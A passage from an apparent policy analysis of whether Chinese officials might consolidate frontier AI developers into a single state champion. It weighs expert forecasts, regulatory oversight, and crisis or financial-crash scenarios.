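The average for a champion is 22.5%, and Zhang's estimate accounts for half of it. These are guesses by four informed colleagues about a specific kind of model, not about the chance that China will end up with one lineage. Schneider gave a low figure mainly because he thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies how much China needs private firms for breakthroughs.

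Zakaria objects that officials couldn't seize a dangerous model before its release unless they knew it was dangerous, and the published filing tests don't cover hacking or biological weapons. Zhang replies that the CAC probably talks to developers often enough to find out. But Ottinger points out that the people with enough expertise to brief the government also have a stake in the AI race. A developer hoping to become the champion could exaggerate its model's power, while one that wanted to publish its weights could understate it.

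Since July, officials have shown little sign of taking over frontier models. The October export proposal would give open releases near-automatic licences, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The two forecasts also differ over what happens if China falls further behind. In AI 2027, falling behind persuades China's leaders to centralise. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes almost the opposite pattern since 2017, in which officials have tightened control when they felt strong and given companies more room when they felt weak. If the pattern holds, Chinese developers would get more chips and fewer rules after an American breakthrough, and officials would be more likely to take control of a developer after a Chinese one. But the pattern comes from a short period in which nobody in power believed that one model could decide a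 war.

A military crisis would be a stronger reason to centralise. If a conflict over Taiwan cut off imported chips and memory, officials could use their mobilisation powers, and the military would have first claim on the remaining machines. A serious cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model would more likely lead to stricter release rules than to a merger, because merging the developers would not affect weights people had already downloaded.

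A financial crash could reduce the number of developers without Beijing making any decision about general intelligence. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered within two years, while the state kept funding new ones. Most were far too small to train a frontier model. But if investors also abandoned Moonshot or Z.ai, state funds might be the only buyers willing to keep an independent developer running. The central government could then own several developers, as it owned both trainmakers before merging them.
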